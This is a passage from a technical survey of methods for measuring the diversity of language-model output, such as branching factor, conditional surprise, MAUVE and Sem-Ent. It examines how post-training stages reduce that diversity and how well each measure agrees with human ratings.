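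The branching factor averages entropy within each response and then across responses, so every response has the same weight, however long it is. Cheng and colleagues propose an alternative, generation perplexity, that weights every token equally by dividing the expected total entropy by the expected length. Suppose half of a model's responses have 10 tokens with an average entropy of 1, and the other half have 1,000 tokens with an average of 0.1. The branching factor is then 1.73, and the generation perplexity is 1.12. Cheng and colleagues found that generation perplexity suited mathematics and code, and the branching factor suited open-ended tasks such as stories.

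Neither version shows where in a response the choices occur. Yang and Holtzman give an example with two-token responses. One model chooses evenly between two tokens at each step, and another chooses evenly among four at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have four equally likely responses, so both have a branching factor of 2. Plotting the branching factor by position distinguishes the two models. The early choices probably matter more to a writer who wants different story ideas.

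### Which stage of training narrows the output?

Researchers can track the branching factor through post-training if the developer publishes the model's intermediate versions. Yang and Holtzman did this for OLMo-2 and for models from RLHFlow, an open-source training project. The first stage of post-training trains the model on example answers. The second trains it on human or machine preferences, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Khoriaty and colleagues also used the stages of OLMo-2 7B to test conditional surprise.

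Karouzos and colleagues asked a similar question about Olmo 3, but compared the embeddings of sampled responses. The table shows results from both studies. The Olmo 3 figures are percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Models | Measure | Drop from example answers | Drop from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Branching factor | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | Branching factor | 14.9% | 25.6% |
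| RLHFlow | Branching factor | From 4.05 to 2.35 | From 2.35 to 2.17 |
| Olmo 3 Think | Embedding distance | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Embedding distance | 38% | 23% |

Neither study finds the same stage responsible for the drop in every model. Training on example answers causes the larger drop in four of the five rows, and training on preferences does in OLMo-2 13B. The story test for the branching factor used only 11 human-written plots, so the difference between the two OLMo-2 sizes is less certain than the precise percentages make it look. In the RLHFlow models, DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward both ended at 2.17, but repeating DPO with fresh answers from the updated model preserved more of the breadth. Yang and Holtzman suggest that the fresh answers exposed the model to options that a fixed set of preferences would leave out.

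Karouzos and colleagues could better explain why the stages differ because the Think and Instruct versions went through the same kinds of training with different data. The Think version learned from the written reasoning of only two other models and lost most of its diversity at once. The Instruct version started from the Think model's first stage, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. It then lost more during preference training. After the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, the Think version had 38% of the base model's diversity and the Instruct version had 34%. Models trained only with such rewards kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think version.

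The numbers in the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. The studies used different models and tasks, and Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1. They also removed the reasoning that Think models write before their answers, so their score covers only the final answer. A branching factor computed over the whole output would mostly reflect the reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer.

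With sampled responses, we can also check how much of the lost diversity remains missing when we count only correct responses. The branching factor doesn't show this because it averages over all responses. Karouzos and colleagues graded the responses on six tasks and recalculated diversity among the correct ones. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the models had narrowed the range of good answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the lost diversity came from wrong programs the models had stopped writing.

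## How can diversity be scored when the model's own probabilities are hidden?

Computing the branching factor requires next-token distributions, which many companies withhold and human writers don't have. Researchers can instead run a separate scoring model over a set of responses and measure how much the responses help it predict one another. They can also collect a large body of generated text and compare it with text that people wrote.

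### Surprise that falls as responses accumulate

Khoriaty and colleagues use a scoring model to calculate conditional surprise, which is how surprising each response is once the model has processed the earlier ones. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the prompt and all n responses into one text, with labels such as "Response A" and "Response B".
2. Run the scoring model over this text and add up the surprise of the tokens in each response, in bits (with logarithms to base 2).
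3. Divide each total by the number of bytes in the response. An English letter takes one byte, so this is roughly the surprise per character.
4. Repeat with the responses in other random orders, and average the results for each position.

This gives a curve with n points. The first point, a₁, is the surprise of a response that follows only the prompt. The last point, aₙ, is the surprise of a response that follows all the others. aₙ equals the response's surprise on its own minus the information the other responses provide about it. A set therefore gets a high aₙ only if its responses are hard to predict individually and have little in common.

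Dividing a text's total surprise by its length in bytes allows comparisons between scoring models with different tokenizers, since the number of bytes doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. Khoriaty and colleagues found that surprise per byte worked better than total surprise, but they did not investigate why.

The averaging in step 4 is needed because one odd response raises the curve wherever it falls in the ordering. Khoriaty and colleagues compared averages over 3 and 100 orderings on five artificial response sets, and two of the five sets changed rank under each of their scoring models. They used 25 to 100 orderings in their experiments. With ten responses and 50 orderings, the full score takes 50 runs over the combined text and ten shorter runs over the individual responses.

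In one test, the researchers collected 20 short texts about rain and varied the number of formats, such as haiku, recipe and legal disclaimer, from one to ten. The total surprise at the last position rose steadily with the number of formats, from 9.3 bits with one to 77.8 bits with ten.

The number of responses also affects the score. A scoring model with enough examples can predict even a varied source fairly well, so the curve keeps falling and has no natural floor. Two sources' scores are comparable only if the researcher scores the same number of responses from each.

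### The coherence factor

Random characters would get a very high aₙ. If each character is an even choice among the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard, it carries log₂ 95, or about 6.6 bits, however many earlier responses the model has processed. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore multiply aₙ by a coherence factor,

C = 2^(−h),

where h is the average surprise per byte when the scoring model processes each response separately, after the prompt alone. If h is 0.8, C is 0.57. If h is 7, C is 0.008. The final score is C × aₙ.

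They tested the score on five kinds of artificial response set, with ten responses per set. They expected the set of coherent texts in several formats to score highest, the mixture of coherent and incoherent texts to fall in the middle, and the other three to score low. They computed the scores with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-3B, a newer base model with 3 billion.

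| Response set | C, GPT-2 | aₙ, GPT-2 | Score, GPT-2 | C, Qwen | aₙ, Qwen | Score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.005 | 6.94 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 6.68 | 0.05 |
| Several formats, words scrambled | 0.10 | 1.85 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.40 | 0.29 |
| Several formats, coherent | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
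| Coherent and incoherent mixed | 0.26 | 2.02 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Both scoring models ranked the random characters last and the paraphrases below the coherent formats, as intended. But both ranked the mixture first, and Qwen also ranked the scrambled texts above the coherent ones.

Khoriaty and colleagues attribute the scrambled result to Qwen picking up the template the scrambled texts shared. But that would lower the set's aₙ, and so its score, and the score was higher with Qwen. The surprise of the scrambled set also fell by about the same proportion under both models, 43% with GPT-2 and 41% with Qwen. The table suggests two other causes. Qwen predicts scrambled text better from the start, so the coherence factor for that set is twice as high as with GPT-2. Qwen also predicts the coherent formats much better after a few examples, which cuts their aₙ from 0.53 to 0.31. The stronger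 scoring model therefore reduced both the penalty for incoherence and the credit for coherent variety.

The mixture's high score follows from the formula. If the responses in a set reveal nothing about one another, aₙ equals h, and the score is h × 2^(−h). This score is 0.35 when h is 0.5, peaks at about 0.53 when h is 1.44, and falls to 0.25 when h is 4. Mixing fluent and incoherent texts brought the average surprise, h, to 1.90 under GPT-2 and 1.13 under Qwen, both close to 1.44.

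The formula also gives unrelated responses in plain, predictable prose a lower score than unrelated responses in unusual prose, so the score partly measures style. The score can't exceed about 0.53 unless earlier responses make later ones harder to predict, so it can't distinguish well between very varied sets.

Khoriaty and colleagues suggest raising C to a power above 1 to penalize incoherence more, but did not test this. Squaring C in the averages above would put the scrambled set below the coherent one under both models, but the mixture would still come first. Khoriaty and colleagues also propose reporting how much the surprise per byte varies between responses in a set, as a warning sign. This spread was largest for the mixture under both models, although under Qwen it was only slightly larger than for the scrambled set (0.73 against 0.69).

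### Dependence on the scoring model

Khoriaty and colleagues measured how much a single earlier response helps predict a later one, for 15 formats. Under Qwen, an earlier response in the same format lowered the surprise of the later one by 60.5 bits on average, and one in a different format lowered it by 1.9 bits. Under GPT-2, a response in the same format lowered it by 83.0 bits, but one in a different format raised it by 3.7 bits.

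The effect of a different format depends on model size. Across four Llama models, it raised the surprise by 4.9 bits in the smallest (1 billion parameters) but lowered it by 2.1 bits in the largest (70 billion). A larger scoring model can therefore find a shared pattern even in responses that have little in common. Scores from different scoring models are not comparable, so a score means little without the name of the scoring model.

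Khoriaty and colleagues score with base models because post-training would build preferences into the probabilities. A post-trained model might assign a fluent response low probability because it departs from the good behavior the model was trained to show. With Qwen as the scoring model, the method came fairly close to matching an embedding-based measure on response sets that people had labeled as varied or repetitive.

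### The OLMo-2 training stages

The score's most realistic test used the four published stages of OLMo-2 7B: the base model, then the model after training on example answers, after DPO on preferences, and after final training with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Khoriaty and colleagues fixed the formula and wrote down their main predictions before this test. They sampled ten responses per prompt from each stage, at a temperature of 1 and without trimming, for 200 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are. They scored the responses with Qwen2.5-3B.

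The later part of a long response is easier to predict because it has more context before it, so they first cut all 40 responses to each prompt to the length of the shortest. They dropped any prompt where this left fewer than 50 bytes, about nine words, which removed 50 prompts from AlpacaEval and 61 from NoveltyBench.

| Stage | AlpacaEval, 150 prompts | NoveltyBench, 39 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
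| After example answers | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Final version | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The score fell at every stage on both prompt sets. On AlpacaEval, training on example answers accounted for about three-quarters of the total fall. This stage also caused the larger fall in the branching factor that Yang and colleagues measured for the same model. The last step, from 0.286 to 0.281, is very small, and Khoriaty and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

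A text version of the paper gives a p-value of 1.0 for the AlpacaEval step from example answers to DPO, which would mean no evidence of a fall. This is almost certainly a copying error, because Khoriaty and colleagues report that all three planned comparisons, including this one, are significant. The average fall across the 150 prompts is 0.044, or 0.675 standard deviations of the per-prompt differences, which puts it more than eight standard errors from zero (0.675 × √150). They also repeated the analysis on all the prompts without cutting the responses, and all three comparisons had p-values below 10⁻¹³.

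Length matching cuts all 40 responses to the length of the shortest, so for some prompts the score covers little more than the opening sentence, where post-trained models are especially predictable. The stages keep the same order when the responses aren't cut, but the size of the gaps between them might depend on the cutting. The dropped prompts were mostly AlpacaEval prompts on which the base model wrote very little and NoveltyBench prompts that got short answers after the first stage of post-training, so they aren't a random sample.

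The base model's score of 0.481 is already close to the ceiling of 0.53, so the score may understate how much more varied the base model is. The share of the diversity loss at each stage may also depend on the task. Karouzos and colleagues found that training on example answers removed 8% to 73% of the base model's embedding diversity in Olmo 3 Instruct across 15 tasks.

Across individual prompts, the score correlated with EAD and with a measure based on sentence embeddings. Khoriaty and colleagues pooled all four stages for this comparison, so part of the correlation comes from all the measures falling between stages.

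### Comparing generated text with human text

Conditional surprise has no target value, so a higher score always counts as more diverse. Some researchers instead measure whether a set of generated texts covers the same range as a set of human texts. They usually call these measures distributional, referring to the distribution over whole texts rather than over next tokens.

MAUVE, the score that Kobayashi and colleagues used to check GPT-2's output, belongs to this group. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) separates two errors. A model can write text that people would hardly ever write, such as an endless repetition, and it can lack diversity by failing to write text that people do write.

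The Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure either error, depending on which distribution comes first, but it is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to something the first includes. Pillutla and colleagues avoid this by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two. Suppose human texts fall evenly into two groups and a model writes only in the first. The human distribution is (0.5, 0.5), the model's is (1, 0), and their equal mixture is (0.75, 0.25). The divergence from the mixture is 0.29 for the model and 0.14 for the human text.

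With a scaling constant of 5, the two divergences become exp(−5 × 0.29) = 0.24 and exp(−5 × 0.14) = 0.49, which give one point on a curve. Other mixing proportions give the other points, and MAUVE is the area under the curve. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different.

Real texts don't come in ready-made groups, so to compute MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues turn each text into an embedding with GPT-2 Large and sort the human and generated texts together into 500 clusters. They then calculate the share of the human texts and the share of the generated texts that fall in each cluster. Their experiments used 5,000 generated texts for each model and sampling method. The rankings barely changed with a different embedding model or with 100 to 5,000 clusters. The scaling constant changes the scores but not the rankings, so MAUVE values are comparable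 only if researchers use the same constant.

For the largest GPT-2, MAUVE was 0.02 when the program always picked the most probable token, 0.88 with sampling from the full distribution, and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling scored higher than full sampling even though it removes options at every step, so MAUVE doesn't rank systems by diversity. Removing nonsense raised the score more than losing variety lowered it.

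The curve can show this loss even when the single score does not. With Grover, a news-writing model, nucleus sampling produced slightly less text unlike human writing than full sampling did, but it covered less of the range of human writing. Anyone using MAUVE to study diversity should look at the second error separately.

Pillutla and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method. MAUVE's rank correlation with the crowdworkers' judgments was 0.95 for how human the text seemed and 0.81 for how interesting it was, compared with 0.74 and 0.52 for distinct-4. The researchers did not ask about variety, and eight systems from one model family are a small sample.

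### Comparing generated text with training data

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* compares OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo with their own training data by giving each model the first three to five tokens of a passage to continue. The training data usually contains only one continuation of each opening, so researchers can't calculate the entropy of the real continuations for each opening separately.

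When the model's probabilities are hidden, the study uses a kernel entropy based on the similarity of every pair of texts in a sample. For two texts with similarity s, it treats (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2 as probabilities and calculates their entropy. If the texts are identical, s is 1 and the effective number of texts is 1. If they are unrelated, s is 0 and the effective number is 2. If s is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 and the effective number is 1.75. For larger samples, the study replaces these two values with the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the sample size.

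To remove the variety that comes from the openings, the study multiplies the similarity of each pair of continuations by the similarity of their openings. It then calculates the entropy of these products and subtracts the entropy of the openings alone. If two openings are unrelated, both entropies are at their maximum, so the difference is zero whatever the continuations are. If the openings are identical, the difference is the entropy of the continuations. Two different continuations count as diversity only to the extent that their openings are similar.

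The table gives the exponential of this difference, as an effective number of outputs, beside distinct-2 for 20,000 continuations.

| Source of continuations | Effective outputs, OLMo | Distinct-2, OLMo | Effective outputs, Pythia | Distinct-2, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 0.709 | 263 | 0.701 |
| Full sampling | 297 | 0.558 | 242 | 0.564 |
| Nucleus sampling | 287 | 0.516 | 232 | 0.525 |
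| Most probable token | 219 | 0.276 | 176 | 0.266 |

The four sources rank in the same order under both measures for each model, and the results for GPT-Neo are similar. Distinct-3 also shows a gap between training data and model in every case. The continuations are all about equally short, so the length bias of distinct-n is not the main concern. The study still uses distinct-n only as supporting evidence, because it doesn't account for the openings and captures only differences in wording.

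The size of the gap depends on the measure. With full sampling, OLMo's text had 12% fewer effective outputs than the training data and 21% lower distinct-2. For Pythia, the drops were 8% and 20%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, cut distinct-2 by more than 60% in both models but effective outputs by only about a third. Distinct-2 falls quickly when a model often repeats the same word pairs, even if those pairs follow largely unrelated openings.

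Comparing each model with its training corpus also changes which one looks better at preserving variety. OLMo's continuations had more effective outputs than Pythia's, 297 against 242. But OLMo's training corpus was also more varied by this measure, and OLMo's continuations fell further short of it.

The training data also scored higher than every sampling method in longer text, for every tested combination of openings of 8 to 32 tokens and continuations of 16 to 64. The gap was smaller after longer openings, perhaps because they leave less room for choice. For GPT-Neo with full sampling and 64-token continuations, it fell from 64 effective outputs after an 8-token opening to 28 after a 32-token one. The study compared these longer texts by joining embeddings of two-token pieces, so the results probably reflect local wording more than the content of a whole passage.

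### What a reference corpus costs

Diversity can be scored against a reference corpus if researchers can get one. Comparing a model's output with its training data requires only the two sets of text, but few companies publish their training data, so this works only for models whose data is public. MAUVE can score a closed model, but it needs thousands of human texts of the same kind, and the score can change with the choice of texts.

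The measured gap between the training data and the models also depends on how many texts the researcher collects. In the study of training data, the effective number of outputs rose as the sample grew from 5,000 to 20,000 continuations, and it rose faster for the training data than for the models.

A corpus comparison, like other scores for pooled text, can miss repetition within a response set. A model that recited the same memorized human continuation every time it was given a particular prompt could have a MAUVE of 1. Conditional surprise would detect this repetition from ten answers to a single prompt. Researchers can also set a target for conditional surprise by scoring ten human answers to the same prompt with the same scoring model, after cutting all the answers to the same length.

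## Do people find the higher-scoring systems more diverse and more relevant?

Human ratings are expensive, so studies that use them to test diversity measures usually cover only seven to ten systems, and one unusual system can change the result. The results also depend on what the raters saw and which question they answered.

### Ratings of the AvgOut systems

Niu and Bansal paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate replies from seven systems on the Ubuntu conversations. Four of the systems used AvgOut in training. The other three, included for comparison, were the base model, Li and colleagues' mutual-information method (MMI), and VHRED, the 2016 hierarchical model with latent variables. Each system got 100 annotations. Workers saw the replies in random order, without system names, and scored them for plausibility (whether the reply makes sense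 in context) and content richness (whether it is diverse and informative).

Niu and Bansal also measured relevance automatically. A program extracts technical verbs ("activities"), such as "install", and technical nouns ("entities"), such as "root", from the model's reply and the human reply to the same message. The F1 score is high only if most of the model's terms appear in the human reply and most of the human's terms in the model's. It is low for every system because an open-ended message has many good replies and the human wrote only one.

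| System | Plausibility | Content richness | Activity F1 (%) | Entity F1 (%) | Distinct-1 | Frequency-share score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.46 | 2.62 | 3.30 | 1.81 | 0.0074 | 0.5335 |
| MMI | 3.57 | 2.92 | 5.17 | 3.11 | 0.0076 | 0.6263 |
| VHRED | 3.54 | 3.12 | 5.94 | 3.52 | 0.0076 | 0.6893 |
| AvgOut loss term | 3.62 | 3.34 | 6.83 | 4.77 | 0.0082 | 0.7305 |
| AvgOut control label (LFT) | 3.83 | 3.47 | 7.55 | 5.05 | 0.0056 | 0.6903 |
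| AvgOut reward | 3.61 | 2.88 | 5.80 | 3.62 | 0.0074 | 0.6518 |
| Loss term and reward | 3.67 | 3.23 | 8.05 | 5.47 | 0.0074 | 0.7200 |

The control-label system, LFT, got the best ratings for plausibility and richness but had the lowest distinct-1. Longer replies might explain the low distinct-1, but Niu and Bansal don't report lengths.

They concluded that distinct-n matched their observations poorly but did not calculate a correlation. Calculated from their published tables, the Spearman correlation with content richness across the seven systems is −0.02 for distinct-1, 0.39 for distinct-2 and 0.86 for the frequency-share score. That score falls when a system's most common words and sentences make up more of its output.

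These figures depend heavily on LFT. Without it, the correlations over the other six systems are 0.62 for distinct-1, 0.89 for distinct-2 and 0.94 for the frequency-share score, so distinct-2 does badly almost entirely because of one system. Some of the rating gaps are also very small, although Niu and Bansal report that nearly all the gaps are statistically significant, including the one between MMI's 3.57 and VHRED's 3.54 for plausibility. If workers gave whole-number ratings, that gap is three points in total over 100 ratings, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

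Niu and Bansal never compared AvgOut's own score with the ratings. The frequency-share score's high correlation doesn't validate AvgOut, because that score comes from generated text. The evidence for AvgOut is that three of the four systems trained with it beat all three comparison systems on both ratings. The fourth, trained only with the reward, had lower richness than MMI and VHRED.

The F1 scores are also a weaker measure of relevance than they seem. Activity F1 has a rank correlation of 0.86 with both plausibility and richness. A reply without technical terms can't match any in the human reply, so F1 rewards specific replies as well as relevant ones. In both example conversations that Niu and Bansal print, the base model answers "what do you mean?", which fits but has no technical terms. In the one about Java, LFT answers "it says that the java version is not installed", which raises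 a technical point the other person can act on.

### Ratings of sets of replies

Liu and colleagues tested EAD, the length-adjusted version of distinct-1, on sets of replies from ten systems. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had trained these systems on everyday conversations (DailyDialog) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles) for *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2021). Liu and colleagues drew 100 sets of 15 replies from each system. A worker saw ten sets side by side, one from each system, and scored each set from 1 to 50. At least three workers rated every set.

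| Correlation with ratings | Distinct-1, DailyDialog | EAD, DailyDialog | Distinct-1, OpenSubtitles | EAD, OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.67 (p < 0.05) | 0.70 (p < 0.05) | 0.56 (p < 0.1) | 0.60 (p < 0.1) |
| Spearman | 0.42 (p < 0.1) | 0.62 (p < 0.1) | 0.62 (p < 0.1) | 0.65 (p < 0.05) |
| Kendall's tau | 0.27 | 0.47 (p < 0.1) | 0.51 (p < 0.05) | 0.56 (p < 0.05) |

Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The significance levels come from Liu and colleagues, but the one for distinct-1's Spearman correlation on DailyDialog must be wrong, because a correlation of 0.42 across ten systems has a p-value of about 0.23.

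EAD did better than distinct-1 in all six comparisons, but four of the gaps are only 0.03 to 0.05. With ten systems, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.13 to 0.92. The larger gaps are in the DailyDialog rankings, where two systems show the effect of the length adjustment. The plain model wrote the shortest replies (8.29 tokens on average), and workers rated it the least diverse of the ten, while distinct-1 ranks it fifth and EAD seventh. The FACE system wrote the second-longest replies (10.62 tokens), and workers rated it fourth, while distinct-1 ranks it seventh and EAD fifth.

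Much of the Pearson correlation comes from AdaLab, Wang and colleagues' proposed system, which has by far the highest scores on both measures and the highest ratings. Without it, the DailyDialog correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.34 for distinct-1 and from 0.70 to 0.40 for EAD. Both measures pick out the top-rated system but rank the other nine much less accurately.

The workers' instructions also favored EAD. They defined lexical diversity as the use of many different words, but told workers to judge whether a set was diverse for its length instead of counting distinct words, because new words are harder to add as a sentence gets longer. EAD rests on the same reasoning, so the ratings can't show whether people would adjust for length without being told to. The ratings also don't show whether EAD captures differences in meaning.

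Liu and colleagues discarded workers whose scores correlated below 0.65 with the average. This removes careless workers, but also careful ones with a different idea of diversity, so the remaining ratings agree more than unfiltered ratings would.

Wang and colleagues published the count entropy of the same ten systems, so we can compare it with the ratings that Liu and colleagues collected. The Spearman correlation between single-token count entropy and the ratings is 0.67 on DailyDialog and 0.75 on OpenSubtitles, slightly higher than EAD's 0.62 and 0.65. Average reply length correlates with the ratings at 0.48 on DailyDialog and −0.04 on OpenSubtitles, so it is not a reliable sign of diversity.

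### Ratings of variety in meaning

*Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* tests its metric Sem-Ent, the entropy of replies over groups with similar meanings. The study built eight systems by combining two dialogue models with four ways of choosing tokens. Raters saw two systems' replies to the same ten messages and chose the more diverse set. Each of the 28 pairs of systems got 25 judgments.

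The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these judgments into one score per system. The model gives each system a strength θ and sets the probability that system i beats system j to exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)). The fitted strengths serve as the human ratings, and the table shows how closely several measures matched them.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
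| Distinct-3 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Count entropy, single words | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Count entropy, pairs | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Count entropy, triples | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Count entropy, runs of four | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| MAUVE | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Sem-Ent | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Sem-Ent agreed best with the raters and was the only measure whose correlations with the diversity ratings were significant at the 5% level. This fits the idea that people notice differences in meaning more than in wording. But the correlation for count entropy is 0.45 with two-word sequences, 0.70 with three-word sequences and 0.39 with four-word sequences. Nothing about three-word sequences explains such a jump, so chance probably plays a large part with only eight systems, and it could also explain part of Sem-Ent's 0.81.

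MAUVE's low score is less surprising, because the human replies it uses as a reference are often generic. Almost half of the replies in the DailyDialog training set fall into the five most common of 20 groups, so a system can match the human replies well without seeming varied to a rater.

These studies are all small, but in each one a measure that uses word frequencies had a higher rank correlation with the ratings than distinct-1 did. That measure was the frequency-share score in the Ubuntu study and single-word count entropy in the other two.

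### What people miss when they rate one response at a time

Workers in the Ubuntu study judged whether individual replies were rich and plausible, not whether a system's replies differed from one another. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) explains why ratings of this kind can't reveal missing variety. Suppose people answer a message with one of four sentences, each equally often, and a system always gives the same one. Each of its replies looks human, so a rater who sees one reply at a time can't tell the system from a person.

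Hashimoto and colleagues combine ratings with the model's probabilities in a score called HUSE. It measures how often the best possible classifier would wrongly guess whether a person or the model wrote a sentence. They prove that this classifier needs only two numbers for each sentence, the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the model would. The classifier guesses whichever source was more likely to write the sentence.

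In the example, people write each of the four sentences with a probability of 0.25, while the model always writes the same one. The classifier therefore attributes that sentence to the model and the other three to people. If half the test sentences come from each source, it is wrong only about the human copies of the model's sentence, which are an eighth of all sentences. HUSE is twice this error rate, or 0.25. HUSE is 0 if the classifier is always right and 1 if it can only guess.

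The probability that a person would write a given sentence is unknown, so Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers how typical each sentence was and averaged the answers. On Reddit comments, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentences occurred. The researchers paired each average with the sentence's log-probability under the model, divided by its length. They treated the two numbers as coordinates and used each sentence's 16 nearest neighbors to guess whether a person or the model wrote it, with 100 human and 100 model sentences per test.

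Running the same procedure with the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, which measures quality. HUSE-D, which measures diversity, is 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, so it drops when the model's probabilities add information that the ratings lack. In the four-sentence example, raters could only guess, so HUSE-Q is 1 and HUSE-D is 0.25.

| Task | Temperature | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
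| Writing headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 greatly improves the ratings on both tasks, but it lowers HUSE because the better sentences are less varied. For a story about a football team firing its president, the human headline said that the Bills "shake up front office". Raters gave it the same score as the model's more literal headline, 4.3, but the model was very unlikely to write it, since "front office" is an unusual way to refer to those executives.

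HUSE needs the generating model's probabilities, so it can't score a closed system that doesn't provide them. It can show that a model differs from people but can't prove that it matches them, because typicality ratings only approximate the true probabilities. Its scores are also somewhat noisy with 200 sentences, and one HUSE-D score was 1.02, above the intended maximum.

Some researchers ask people only about quality, not diversity. In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020), 602 crowdworkers rated how likely sentences were to appear in a news article. The study measured diversity automatically, partly with count entropy over 50,000 samples per setting, and cited Hashimoto and colleagues for the claim that people find diversity hard to judge. The studies of EAD and Sem-Ent show that people can judge it when they see a set of replies,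 but the set has to be small enough to read.

### Does more diversity make responses less relevant?

Greater diversity doesn't always reduce relevance. Dull dialogue systems often became both more diverse and more relevant, but adding randomness to a system that already samples tends to reduce quality.

In the Ubuntu study, all four AvgOut systems had higher plausibility than the three comparison systems. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when three annotators compared AdaLab with each of nine other systems on 200 messages from each dataset. The score for each pairing was the percentage of comparisons AdaLab won minus the percentage it lost. Against the plain model on DailyDialog, AdaLab was ahead by 12.5 points on coherence with the context and 28.3 on informativeness. On coherence, it never lost to any system more often than it won, although on OpenSubtitles only its lead over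 the plain model was significant. Because every comparison included AdaLab, the results don't show whether the other systems also became more coherent as they became more diverse.

The relationship between probability and quality may explain why these systems could improve on both diversity and relevance. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, had crowdworkers rate 100 sentences to which GPT-2 gave widely different probabilities. Quality rose with the sentence's probability up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell, because the most probable sentences were often repetitive. Fewer than 0.5% of sampled sentences were more probable than that, but a search for the most probable reply can easily produce one. The systems that Wang and colleagues compared always picked the most probable next token, so they may have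 been able to drop dull, repetitive replies without losing good ones.

Models that sample face more of a trade-off between quality and diversity. Zhang and colleagues compared 20 decoding settings on quality, rated by crowdworkers, and diversity, measured as the entropy of the distribution over sentences. All the methods performed about equally at high diversity, but nucleus sampling did best when quality mattered more. Because entropy was their only measure of diversity, the study doesn't show whether people noticed the added variety.

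Researchers disagree about whether min-p, a later sampling method, improves both quality and diversity. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) reports that people rated its output higher than nucleus sampling's on both measures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the ratings and found that the original analysis had omitted a third of them, the ratings for ordinary sampling with only a temperature setting. In the settings meant to produce high diversity, they ran 12 tests of whether min-p beat ordinary or nucleus sampling. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. In a second human study, min-p scored higher than the other methods only at settings where its own quality and diversity scores were below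 those it achieved at other settings.

Training can sometimes add variety with few drawbacks. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) compared three ways of training Llama-3.1-8B to write more varied stories. For 30 prompts, three people rated each set of five stories from 1 to 5 for quality and diversity. The last two columns show automatic scores from a separate test with ten stories for each of 100 prompts. Prompt adherence is the share of stories that a language model judged to follow the prompt.

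| Training method | Quality, people | Diversity, people | Embedding distance | Prompt adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.135 | 0.999 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.236 | 0.834 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.226 | 0.981 |

DDPO had the largest embedding distance, but only 1.7% of its stories were complete, and people rated its sets barely more diverse than DQO's. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that raters give little credit for variety among bad stories. Tevet and Berant's pilot raters did the same with badly written sets. If raters judge this way, a measure that ignores quality will disagree with people even when it measures variety correctly. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites Tevet and Berant's finding as a reason for collecting diversity ratings from a language model instead of from people.

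DQO's low diversity rating also shows that a gain on some tasks may not carry over to others. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), which proposed DQO, people compared four responses from the trained model with four from a baseline on each of 18 prompts from four benchmarks. They tended to judge DQO's set more diverse, with a preference score that averaged 0.66 and never fell below 0.50, which would presumably mean no preference. In the story test, DQO averaged 0.380 for variety of genre, tone, style and names, almost the same as the model before training (0.378).

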